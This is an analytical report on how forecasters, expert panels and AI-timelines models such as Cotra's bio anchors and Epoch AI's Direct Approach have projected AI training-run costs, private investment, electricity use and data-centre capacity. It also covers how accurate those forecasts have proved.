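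Participants may have misunderstood this rule. Cotra had argued in 2020 that the most expensive unreleased model had probably already cost 2 to 8 times as much as the largest published one. Hadshar could not tell whether the forecasters disagreed with Cotra, overlooked the point or misread the resolution criteria. One argument the organisers listed for lower forecasts was that the most expensive experiments might not be public. This argument makes sense only for someone who expects the judges to miss such experiments or thinks that unpublished experiments do not count.

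Correcting for secrecy would have improved the forecast a great deal. If the most expensive published run cost $10 million in 2022, Cotra's multiple would have put the most expensive secret run at $20 million to $80 million. The cost of GPT-4, then unannounced, was in or at the top of that range. A forecaster who accepted her argument could not have given a 95th percentile of $70 million for a date more than two years away.

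The phrase "by the end of" causes a smaller problem. It suggests that the answer is the most expensive run up to that date, which can never fall, even if later runs cost less. The team that foresaw a possible reduction in costs after 2030 may have been thinking of the most expensive run in a particular year. Spending on new models does sometimes fall. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

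One participant doubted whether a single AI experiment would still be a coherent idea in 2050, since developers might improve the same model continuously. This is a fair objection to the question and could be a reason for a low forecast, but the same participant thought AI might by then produce a large share of the world's output and justify very large expenditure.

### What participants could have known in 2022

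Hadshar points out that when the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, outsiders did not know how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4. Epoch AI later estimated that the run had cost about $50 million by August of that year. By that estimate, the $35 million forecast was already too low when it closed. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament and announced GPT-4 in March 2023. A reader of Hadshar's assessment defended the forecasts on these grounds, calling them "still low, but not ridiculous".

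For 2024, that defence is fairly good. Published training runs did show a pause in growth between 2018 and 2021. Cotra, who expected rapid growth, had thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but no published run came close. Participants who saw those predictions fail had some reason to distrust her forecast of $1 billion for 2025.

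Better information was available, though. Another reader noted that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, three years before the tournament, and that roughly half of it was in the form of computing. A single run at the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030 would have used half of that computing budget. A laboratory could therefore already afford far more than $35 million, although the investment does not show how much OpenAI would spend on one run.

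Participants could also have extrapolated from GPT-3 without knowing anything about GPT-4. By then, the researchers who later formed Epoch AI had published doubling times of 6 and 10 months for training compute. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.3 each year, extrapolating from GPT-3's cost of $4.6 million in mid-2020 gives about $720 million for a run at the end of 2024 at the faster growth rate and about $60 million at the slower one. The estimate for GPT-4.5 lies between the two, and both extrapolations are above the superforecasters' median.

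Such a range would have been wide, but it would have contained the actual figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters did no better than simple trend extrapolation across the tournament as a whole. However, extrapolating from OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months had failed badly not long before. That failure seems to have made participants doubt that growth would continue, although the newer data only gave them reason to expect slower growth.

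The defence is much weaker for 2030 and 2050. The forecasters did not know GPT-4's cost, which excuses their low starting point but does not explain why they expected costs to grow by less than 6% a year after 2030. Hadshar was personally inclined to "basically ignore" the tournament's forecasts of long-term growth because the near-term ones already looked so wrong. She instead chose a doubling time of 3 years and a cost of $650 million for the most expensive run by 2025. She disclosed her work with the Forecasting Research Institute since November 2022 as a possible source of bias, though her criticism went against the institute's interest.

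## Expert forecasts of AI investment and data centres since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has more participants than the 2022 tournament, and its organisers survey them about once a month. They do not seem to have repeated the tournament's question about the most expensive training run. Their closest questions are about private investment in AI companies, AI's share of US electricity and the capacity of the largest data centres.

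### Who is on the panel

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

The organisers wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, researchers who had written top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI, people who had worked on the largest models or at well-funded AI companies, and research staff at think tanks. Invitees could also recommend others.

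Computer scientists make up only 22% of the experts, though ten of them are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI. Another 20 panellists work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and some of them may have seen actual training budgets. Industry professionals were the hardest group to recruit. Only 57 of the 1,640 on the organisers' lists took part (3.5%), compared with 8.5% of the computer scientists.

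Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people first invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. The organisers weight the answers to correct for both differences, which hardly changes the main results.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spends 44 minutes on the five or six questions in each survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90. Most questions come with background information and a recent figure to start from.

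### Private investment

In autumn 2025, panellists forecast global private investment in AI, in billions of US dollars, for 2027 and 2030. The organisers will judge the forecasts against Our World in Data's series, which covers start-ups that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. Panellists saw that the total for 2024 was about $130 billion.

The table shows the experts' forecasts for this question and the electricity question, how much the experts disagreed, and how uncertain the typical expert was.

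| Forecast | Median | Middle half of experts' medians | Typical expert's 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2027 | $200 billion | $169–268 billion | $150–260 billion |
| Private investment, 2030 | $260 billion | $196–400 billion | $175–400 billion |
| AI's share of US electricity, 2027 | 4% | 3–6.4% | 2–7% |
| AI's share of US electricity, 2030 | 7% | 5–10% | 4.5–12% |
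| AI's share of US electricity, 2040 | 12% | 8–19.7% | 6–20% |

The median expert expected investment to double in six years, or grow about 12% a year. Many panellists with higher forecasts pointed out that investment had grown more than 30% a year since 2013. At 30%, it would reach about $630 billion in 2030. A tenth of the experts expected more than $750 billion.

In 2025, investment passed the median forecast for 2030. It grew 127.5% that year, according to Neodata Group's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly report on AI. Growth at that rate from $130 billion implies investment of about $296 billion in 2025. The typical expert had given only a 25% chance that investment would exceed $260 billion in 2027.

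The 2030 forecast could still prove right if the boom ends, but the panel's starting point was out of date, as the tournament's had been in 2022. The same 12% yearly growth from the 2025 total would give about $530 billion in 2030. That total was not available when the panel answered, but much of the year had passed, and one panellist noted that OpenAI had already raised billions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that a small number of companies and deals account for much of the investment, so adding up the largest deals announced before the panel answered would probably have given a better starting point than the 2024 total.

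Even a perfect forecast of this series would not predict training spending, because the series leaves out most of Google's and Meta's own spending and includes start-ups that train no large models. It could also fall while training spending rises. One panellist expected leading companies to raise less private capital as they matured, merged or found other sources of funding. Anthropic already relies partly on chips that other companies bought with borrowed money.

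### Electricity

For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts forecast in August and September 2025 what percentage of US electricity would go to "training and deploying AI systems", measured by the consumption of specialised AI servers. No official figure existed, so the organisers supplied their own estimate of 1.0% for 2024.

AI's share of US electricity use does not appear to have overtaken the median expert's forecast of 4% for 2027. LPL's *Imagining the Unthinkable for AI Investors* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres worldwide will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, with AI servers accounting for 31%, or about 175 terawatt-hours. Regional figures in the property firm JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* imply that the United States has about 45% of the world's data-centre capacity. If it also has 45% of the AI servers, they will use about 79 terawatt-hours,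 or just under 2% of US electricity. If it has 70% of them, the share is about 3%. In either case, consumption would have to grow quickly to reach 4% in 2027.

The forecast covers serving users as well as training. A 2024 white paper that the organisers gave panellists as background attributed 40% of AI's energy use to training and development. The question excludes training runs abroad. AI's share can also fall if electric cars increase the country's total consumption.

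Electricity is also a small part of the cost. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year, while Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping it costs about $38 billion. Training costs could therefore change a great deal with little change in electricity use.

### Data-centre capacity

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the worldwide capacity of hyperscale data centres at the end of 2026, 2027 and 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* uses the International Energy Agency (IEA) definition of a hyperscale site, which is one with a capacity of 100 megawatts. The IEA estimates that such sites had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 92 gigawatts, which implies growth of about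 17% a year from 2024 and is within the IEA's range of 62 to 108 gigawatts.

Company budgets suggest this is too low. Ten days before the survey opened, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) forecast that the five largest cloud companies would spend about $602 billion on capital projects in 2026. Four companies alone now plan to spend more than $720 billion. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that financial analysts expect five companies to spend $5.3 trillion by 2030, after $1.1 trillion in the past five years.

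At $38 billion per gigawatt, the 56 gigawatts of growth in the median forecast would cost about $2.1 trillion, or 40% of the spending the analysts expect. The forecast can still be right if the companies spend the rest on smaller sites, replacements for old chips and other projects, or if they cannot get enough power.

McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* also implies a higher number. It projects at least 90 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States by 2030, with about 70% of it, or 63 gigawatts, going to the large cloud companies. If the United States has half of the world's hyperscale capacity, the global total would be about 126 gigawatts, well above the IEA's range. However, McKinsey's figure includes space that the companies rent, some of it probably in sites too small to meet the IEA's definition.

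These differences in definition make it hard to check the forecast against figures other than the IEA's own. ABI Research's *Hyperscaler Data Center Capacity to Surge More Than 6x by 2035* gives 24 gigawatts for 2025, less than the IEA's figure for 2024, because it counts the power drawn by working computer equipment rather than the full capacity of the sites.

Estimates for AI alone differ even more. McKinsey's *Data center demands* puts AI's capacity needs at 44 gigawatts in 2025, while Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) counts only about 2.3 gigawatts of "AI-focused" capacity in July 2026. The lower figure must exclude most of the data centres where AI runs, since OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Both firms expect roughly 150 gigawatts by 2030, so McKinsey's forecast implies a 3.5-fold rise and Structure Research's implies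 a 66-fold rise.

### Bubble, revenue and power supply

Many panellists with low forecasts thought AI was in a bubble. They compared it with the dot-com boom, cited warnings from Deutsche Bank and the consultancy Bain, and argued that companies were spending billions on data centres while losing money on AI. One used the frequency of recessions since 1929 to estimate a 61% chance of a US recession by 2030. That estimate alone is a weak reason for a low 2030 forecast, because a recession in 2027 could be over by then.

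Revenue has since grown faster than many forecasters expected. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, a member of the panel, had forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies, which now looks too high.

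DataCenterNews cites a JLL analysis in which 97% of data centre capacity was occupied and tenants had already committed to 77% of the capacity under construction. These commitments offer limited protection if demand for AI falls, since many tenants depend on that same demand. S&P Global finds that capital spending relative to depreciation has exceeded its dot-com peak, but that financing is not yet as fragile as it was then.

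Arguments about power supply have proved more accurate. Forecasters with low estimates expected permits, transmission lines, cooling water and chip supplies to slow construction. Those with high estimates pointed to the companies' huge commitments, and one suggested that small nuclear reactors could supply new sites. JLL still reports four-year delays for grid connections. These delays could explain why investment exceeded the panel's forecast but electricity use did not.

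Panellists also disagreed about whether better chips and algorithms would reduce electricity use. Some expected that they would, and several cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as an example. Others expected developers to use every saving to train and run more AI. Laboratories' spending has so far matched the second group's expectation.

Forecasters cited their beliefs about AI progress when explaining their electricity forecasts. Those with high forecasts typically expected larger models to keep bringing better results, and one thought superintelligence by 2040 was more likely than not. Those with low forecasts often expected diminishing returns. These explanations do not show how much the beliefs changed the forecasts, but they do connect views on AI progress to expected electricity use, which surveys of machine-learning researchers mostly do not.

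### Experts and superforecasters

In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for 2024 training costs was 1.7 times the superforecasters'. In LEAP the two groups are much closer:

| Forecast for 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of US electricity | 7% | 6% |
| Hyperscale capacity | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |

The difference in capacity was not statistically significant, and the two groups' investment forecasts were also similar. The public's median forecast for investment in 2030 was lower, at $183 billion.

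Murphy and colleagues also found few differences among computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy researchers, so a panel with more computer scientists would probably have given similar answers. But their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because all the groups saw the same background figures. The investment forecast shows that they could all be wrong in the same direction.

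### What later surveys have asked

Later surveys covered security, robotics, the economy and the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth survey, from May and June 2026. The institute says the next will cover AI's benefits. Its published highlights include no forecasts of training costs, training compute or companies' capital spending.

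METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a separate pilot survey on "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with improvements in how well developers use it. Experts gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. This was closer to a cost forecast but still not one, because better algorithms could cause such an acceleration without any extra spending.

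The organisers plan to start repeating earlier questions in the second year. In spring 2026 they repeated one from the first survey, about AI's effect on society by 2040, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts. Repeating the investment question would show whether both groups have also revised their investment forecasts.

### From gigawatts to the cost of a training run

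To turn the capacity forecast into a training cost, an analyst needs at least six further numbers. The example below starts from the median forecast of 92 gigawatts and estimates the amortised cost of the largest training run in 2030:

| Conversion | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity used for AI | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Cost to build and equip one gigawatt | $30 billion | $38 billion | $49 billion |
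| Share of that cost used up each year | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Share of AI compute spending that goes to R&D | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of R&D compute spending that goes to final training runs | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |
| Largest run's share of spending on all final runs | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **Cost of the largest run** | **$0.4 billion** | **$3.8 billion** | **$36 billion** |

With the middle values, 51 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serve AI and cost $1.9 trillion to build and equip. About $385 billion of that value is used up in a year, of which $154 billion goes to R&D and $19 billion to final training runs. The largest run accounts for a fifth of the spending on final training runs, or $3.8 billion.

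Some of these inputs have better support than others:

- **AI's share of capacity:** McKinsey expects about 70% by 2030 across all data centres and puts the share at 54% in 2025, but JLL's figure for 2025 is only about 25%. The share in hyperscale sites may be different.
- **Cost per gigawatt:** The middle value is Epoch AI's. The high one comes from figures in Aigazine, which give a total investment of $6.7 trillion for growth from 82 to 219 gigawatts. The low one assumes cheaper hardware.
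- **Yearly loss of value:** These are guesses. Chips lose value quickly, while buildings and power equipment last much longer.
- **R&D's share:** The middle value borrows the white paper's 40% share of energy use. OpenAI's share was about half in 2025, and it could fall as more people use AI.
- **Final runs' share of R&D:** These are Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. A sample of three companies may not represent the industry in 2030.
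- **The largest run's share:** This is a guess about how many developers will train large models and how unequal their budgets will be.

The highest result is 90 times the lowest. If we treat the low and high values as 10th and 90th percentiles and combine them as in the earlier GPT-4.5 example, there is an 80% chance that the cost is between about $1.4 billion and $10 billion. That is still a sevenfold range, even if the panel's capacity forecast is exactly right.

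The capacity forecast affects the result much less. Replacing 92 gigawatts with either end of the IEA's range changes the middle result only to $2.5 billion or $4.4 billion. Extending Cottier and colleagues' measured trend to the end of 2030 gives about $33 billion, close to the result with every input at its high value. For training costs to stay on that trend, companies would have to build more capacity than the panel expects or devote a much larger share of their compute to a single run.

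## Spending forecasts as inputs to models of when advanced AI arrives

Some models of AI progress estimate when developers will be able to afford enough compute to train very advanced AI, which requires a forecast of future spending. Ajeya Cotra built one of the best known in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The Forecasting Research Institute later replaced her forecasts in the model with the XPT's, which shows how much the spending forecast affects the model's estimate.

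### How Cotra's model works

Cotra's model estimates when someone could train transformative AI (TAI) by comparing the compute needed to train it with the compute a developer could buy. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that she had been picturing a system that could do almost all the tasks of people who work remotely.

Nobody knows how much compute TAI needs, so Cotra used comparisons from biology, which she called anchors. They include the computing power of the human brain, the computation a brain does in a lifetime, and all the computation done during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a probability distribution for the compute TAI would have needed with 2020 algorithms. The anchors together got 90% of the weight, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, and the other 10% covers the chance that all of them are far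 too low.

The rest of the model consists of three forecasts, for spending, hardware prices and algorithms:

*affordable compute = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar*

*required compute = requirement with 2020 algorithms ÷ efficiency gain since 2020*

Cotra's model gives the probability that the affordable compute in a given year is at least as large as the required compute. Her best guess was 8% for 2030, 46% for 2050 and 78% for 2100.

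In Cotra's model, ten times as much spending has the same effect as chips that are ten times cheaper or algorithms that need a tenth of the compute. A spending forecast that is ten times too low therefore cancels out an algorithm forecast that is ten times too optimistic. When Cotra announced the model in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs were not precisely estimated.

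### Her spending forecast, step by step

Cotra originally forecast that a single training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. She started from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, which she estimated cost about $1 million to train. Reaching $1 billion in five years takes ten doublings, or one every six months, which she thought matched the recent pace. She also thought several companies were excited enough about AI to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced only promising research.

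For 2040, she assumed that a company had already paid for the $1 billion run and now saw a chance to build TAI. The company could raise well over $100 billion by using its cash and borrowing against its market value. She expected such companies to grow faster than the economy, and concluded that one could spend hundreds of billions on the whole project. After the project's other costs, about $100 billion would remain for the final training run.

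Spending that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years doubles every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years in her text, but the model uses 2.5 years, which gives only $64 billion in 2040.

Her long-run cap on the cost of one training run is 1% of the largest economy's output, so it grows with that economy at 3% a year. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost 1.7% of a year's output over five years, or about 0.3% a year, and the Apollo programme cost 3.6% over its four peak years, or about 0.9% a year. Her cap therefore allows one training run to cost a larger share of output than either project did in an average year.

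The $1 billion figure rests on a measured trend, while the $100 billion depends on directors and lenders believing that TAI is within reach.

### The 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, mainly because she now thought AI would be transformative once it could automate most AI research, which is easier than automating nearly all remote work. Spending had little to do with the change, and she had become slightly less confident that there would be a $1 billion training run by 2025.

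She also found that she had underestimated by a factor of more than nine how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. Newer chips gave about 2.5 times as much compute for the money, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the public rental price, and developers used chips about 1.5 times as efficiently as she had assumed. At the corrected price, a run costing a little over $100 million uses as much compute as she had expected from $1 billion, so this correction mattered about as much as a tenfold error in spending would have.

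Cotra wrote in the same update that all three forecasts were simple trendlines she hadn't put much thought into. She suggested making investment in research depend on results, because profitable AI products would attract more money than the old trend implied. This seems a clear improvement, though it makes the inputs harder to check separately, because a modeller who expects fast progress will also expect high spending, which produces faster progress.

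Her revised forecast gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2040, but only a 10% chance of arriving in the decade after that. She attributed the drop partly to spending, which companies can raise quickly while it is low, but not once a training run costs tens of billions of dollars.

### Cotra's model with the tournament's forecasts

For the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar took Cotra's public spreadsheet, kept her distribution for the compute TAI requires, and replaced the other inputs with the superforecasters' medians from the XPT:

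| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for the required compute to halve | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Multiplying the first and third rows gives the compute used in the largest training run, which is 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Cotra and about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the superforecasters, a 155-fold difference before any further growth. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is between the two.

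The new inputs cut the chance that enough compute for TAI is affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| XPT, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% |
| XPT, median | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| XPT, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% |

With the median inputs, Hadshar gets a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI, four decades later than Cotra's original median. The aggressive inputs give about 2065, and the conservative ones give a date after 2100.

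The doubling time of spending is the largest cause of the difference. Spending that doubles every 8.4 years grows about 8-fold between 2025 and 2050. At Cotra's rate, it would grow about 1,000-fold, or perhaps 600-fold once the 1% cap takes effect. With the cap, her growth is about 75 times as large. The same calculation for the price of compute gives a 15-fold difference. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, which offsets part of the gap.

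Hadshar got the aggressive result by combining the superforecasters' 95th percentiles for spending and algorithms with their 5th percentile for hardware prices, and the conservative result by doing the reverse. She treats the resulting range as a 90% confidence interval. It is too wide because all three inputs are unlikely to be extreme at once, but also too narrow because each percentile is a group median, which leaves out how much the superforecasters disagreed. The experts' aggressive inputs gave 51% for 2050, the only result from the tournament above Cotra's.

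### What the test leaves out

The XPT questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly. Participants forecast the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get and for savings specific to machine learning. Participants also forecast how efficiently developers could train a program to classify images. Cotra expected progress on such a narrow task to be faster than progress towards TAI, but Hadshar found that adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

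More seriously, the superforecasters probably did not accept the model. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070, with TAI defined as a year in which world output grew more than 15% above its previous peak. Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. The 20% for 2050 therefore shows how Cotra's conclusion changes if the superforecasters are right about spending, prices and algorithms and she is right about everything else, but it is not anyone's forecast.

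The XPT included no forecast of how much compute TAI would require, and the model is very sensitive to that number. If TAI needs little compute, it could arrive soon even if spending is as low as the superforecasters predicted. Cotra's own results also varied widely with her assumptions. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes her probability of TAI by 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive assumptions.

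### The same test on a newer model

Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model in May 2023. It works much like Cotra's model, but estimates the required compute from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its performance. Its default inputs extrapolate past trends. Epoch AI did not present the results as its staff's overall view.

Hadshar repeated the test with this model, using both the superforecasters' and the experts' answers:

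| | Epoch AI's defaults | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Median date of TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance of TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending was again the biggest cause of the difference, closely followed by progress in algorithms. The experts gave the same current cost as Epoch AI, so their 16-year delay comes entirely from slower growth.

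The growth ranges are not quite comparable, since Epoch AI's covers 80% of its probability and the XPT's run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th. The model also uses random numbers, so its results vary between runs. Hadshar averaged five runs for each column and discarded three of about 50 results, which she and Epoch AI's staff considered a glitch. These problems are small compared with a gap of 16 or 29 years. The participants' own views differed even more from the model's output. The experts put the chance of TAI by 2070 at 16%, while the model's estimate with their inputs was 65%.

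Epoch AI had data that did not exist when the tournament closed, which partly excuses the participants. But even Epoch AI's default range now looks low, because Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2.4-fold a year, an increase of 140%.

### Spending is not always the most important input

Both tests identify the input on which two sets of forecasts disagree most, but comparing the forecasts with measured trends gives a different answer. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that Cotra's forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close to what happened. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured rate was about 3 times.

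Effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency) therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold her inputs implied. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 in that threefold gap, and longer training runs, which her model ignored, account for most of the rest.

Her spending forecast for the years after 2025 may still prove far too low. If the largest training run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027 and costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, the largest run will cost $100 billion in 2032, eight years earlier than she forecast.

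Changing the required compute can move the predicted date more than changing any of the forecasts. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to let AI speed up its own development, and his version put full automation of the economy around 2040. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) revises two parts of his model. Using Epoch AI's higher growth rates for compute and algorithms alone moves the date to 2034. Lowering the compute requirement alone from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, based on evidence that AI could already do a little AI research, moves it to 2032. Making both changes gives 2028.

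### Where recent models get their spending figures

The 2025 update of Davidson's model bases its spending input on the past trend of budgets growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, by around 2030 the next generation of data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars, and serving customers would cost about as much again. The update treats spending on that scale as unlikely unless AGI looks very close, so it assumes that compute growth slows gradually from 2025.

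Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a different purpose, which is to project how many models will fall under laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute. But it documents its spending input unusually well. The input is the purchase price of the hardware for the largest run, starting at about $3 billion in early 2025:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Reasoning |
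|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | Companies finish the clusters they are building, then stop expanding |
| Median | $200 billion | The past trend of about 3-fold a year continues |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | Investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon |

Company plans helped set the conservative figure. One cluster under construction, with 400,000 Nvidia chips, would cost about $17 billion. As a check, Epoch AI also asked 13 of its own staff, the only panel involved, to forecast the largest investment in 2028, and chose scenarios that roughly agreed with their average.

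The median scenario depends on a judgement about power supply as well as on the trend. It first reached about $300 billion, but Epoch AI sensibly checked how much electricity all the projected models would need, found the total too high and cut the figure to $200 billion. Growth from $3 billion in early 2025 to $200 billion in 2030 is at most 2.3-fold a year, well below the 3-fold trend.

Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Its predictions of the yearly number of models above each threshold were off by an average of five models when made two years ahead and 8.5 when made five years ahead. But the test extrapolated compute directly, so it did not assess the spending input.

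*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) relies much more on company plans and chip supply. Dean wrote it for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He estimates that packaging and memory limit the growth of chip production, and that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year. In his forecast, the leading company's share of that stock grows 1.5-fold a year, so its compute grows 3.4-fold. Because price-performance improves about 1.4-fold a year, the company's spending has to grow 2.4-fold.

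For 2025, Dean used announced budgets. Microsoft, for example, had announced $80 billion of AI spending, and he assumed that 70% would go to AI servers, up from 55% the year before. He projected that the leading company's yearly compute bill would rise from $6 billion in 2024 to $16 billion in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027. OpenAI did spend $16 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

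Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, combined past data, which gave growth in AI compute of 6.3-fold a year, with Dean's forecast, which gave 3.4-fold. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight because of its detailed analysis, and got 4.1-fold. They call this weighting subjective, and it matters because after four years the higher rate gives almost 12 times as much compute as the lower one. Their forecast can't count as independent support for Dean's, since his has three-quarters of the weight in it.

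### Arguments for and against each source

None of these recent projections takes its spending figure from an outside panel such as the XPT or LEAP. This is understandable given the XPT's forecast of the most expensive run. But panel members can consider events that a trendline can't, such as a recession, a war or a change in investor sentiment, and estimate how likely each is. Modellers lose this benefit when they ask only their own colleagues, who probably read the same data and share many of the same assumptions.

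Past trends are easy to check, and in the XPT as a whole they did about as well as individual forecasters. But they don't show when they will end. Epoch AI's projection and the update of Davidson's model both needed a slowdown added by hand, and OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time shows how wrong a projection can be without one.

Company plans are the best evidence of spending over the next year or two, because much of the money is already under contract and the buildings are under construction. But companies announce total budgets rather than the cost of a training run. Dean assumed that 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to training runs, which would have cost about $2 billion, while Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's final runs that year is $500 million. Dean calls this part of his work a best guess. His later figures also depend on the AI 2027 scenario, in which capable AI agents bring in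 the revenue that pays for more compute, so using those figures to argue that such agents will arrive soon assumes part of the conclusion.

Modellers also have to pick the right measure of cost. Cotra's model takes the compute cost of one training run, while Epoch AI's $200 billion is the price of a whole cluster. At GPT-4's ratio of purchase price to amortised cost, a single run on that cluster would cost about $10 billion.

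Companies have no spending plans for the 2040s, and the current trend, if extended that far, would already have passed any plausible ceiling. A modeller therefore has to estimate what a company or government would be willing to pay, as Cotra did. This estimate may matter less now than it did in 2020. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates the required compute from the length of the coding tasks that AI can already complete, instead of from biology. If that requirement is low enough for developers to meet by the early 2030s, spending in the 2040s has no effect on the arrival date.

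## How accurate researchers' and panels' forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2047 or 2050, so the record covers only nearer-term questions about simple milestones from the researcher surveys, benchmark scores, company revenue and a few famous mathematical problems. On these questions, forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it, with important exceptions. Whether some of the best-known misses count as misses depends on how a judge reads the question.

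### Scoring a forecast

Analysts usually use the Brier score to measure the accuracy of forecasts about events that either happen or don't. They count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, square the difference between that number and the forecast probability, and average the results over all questions. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose that a forecaster makes three predictions about an AI company:

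| Event within a year | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a new model | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Doubles its revenue | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Completes a $1 billion training run | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| **Average** | | | **0.31** |

Most of the total comes from one outcome that the forecaster thought unlikely. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, which is better than this forecaster did across the three questions. Random probabilities score 0.33 on average.

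A score near 0.25 doesn't prove a lack of skill, because some events are hard to predict. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 30% every time will average 0.21. Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people forecast, made this point in its own defense after a critic described its record on AI as close to chance. Its crowd had scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. In a simulation, a crowd whose probabilities were all exactly right scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time.

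Metaculus also publishes a forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. It scored 0.182 on the same questions, a clear improvement, but did slightly worse than the plain crowd forecast on questions about amounts.

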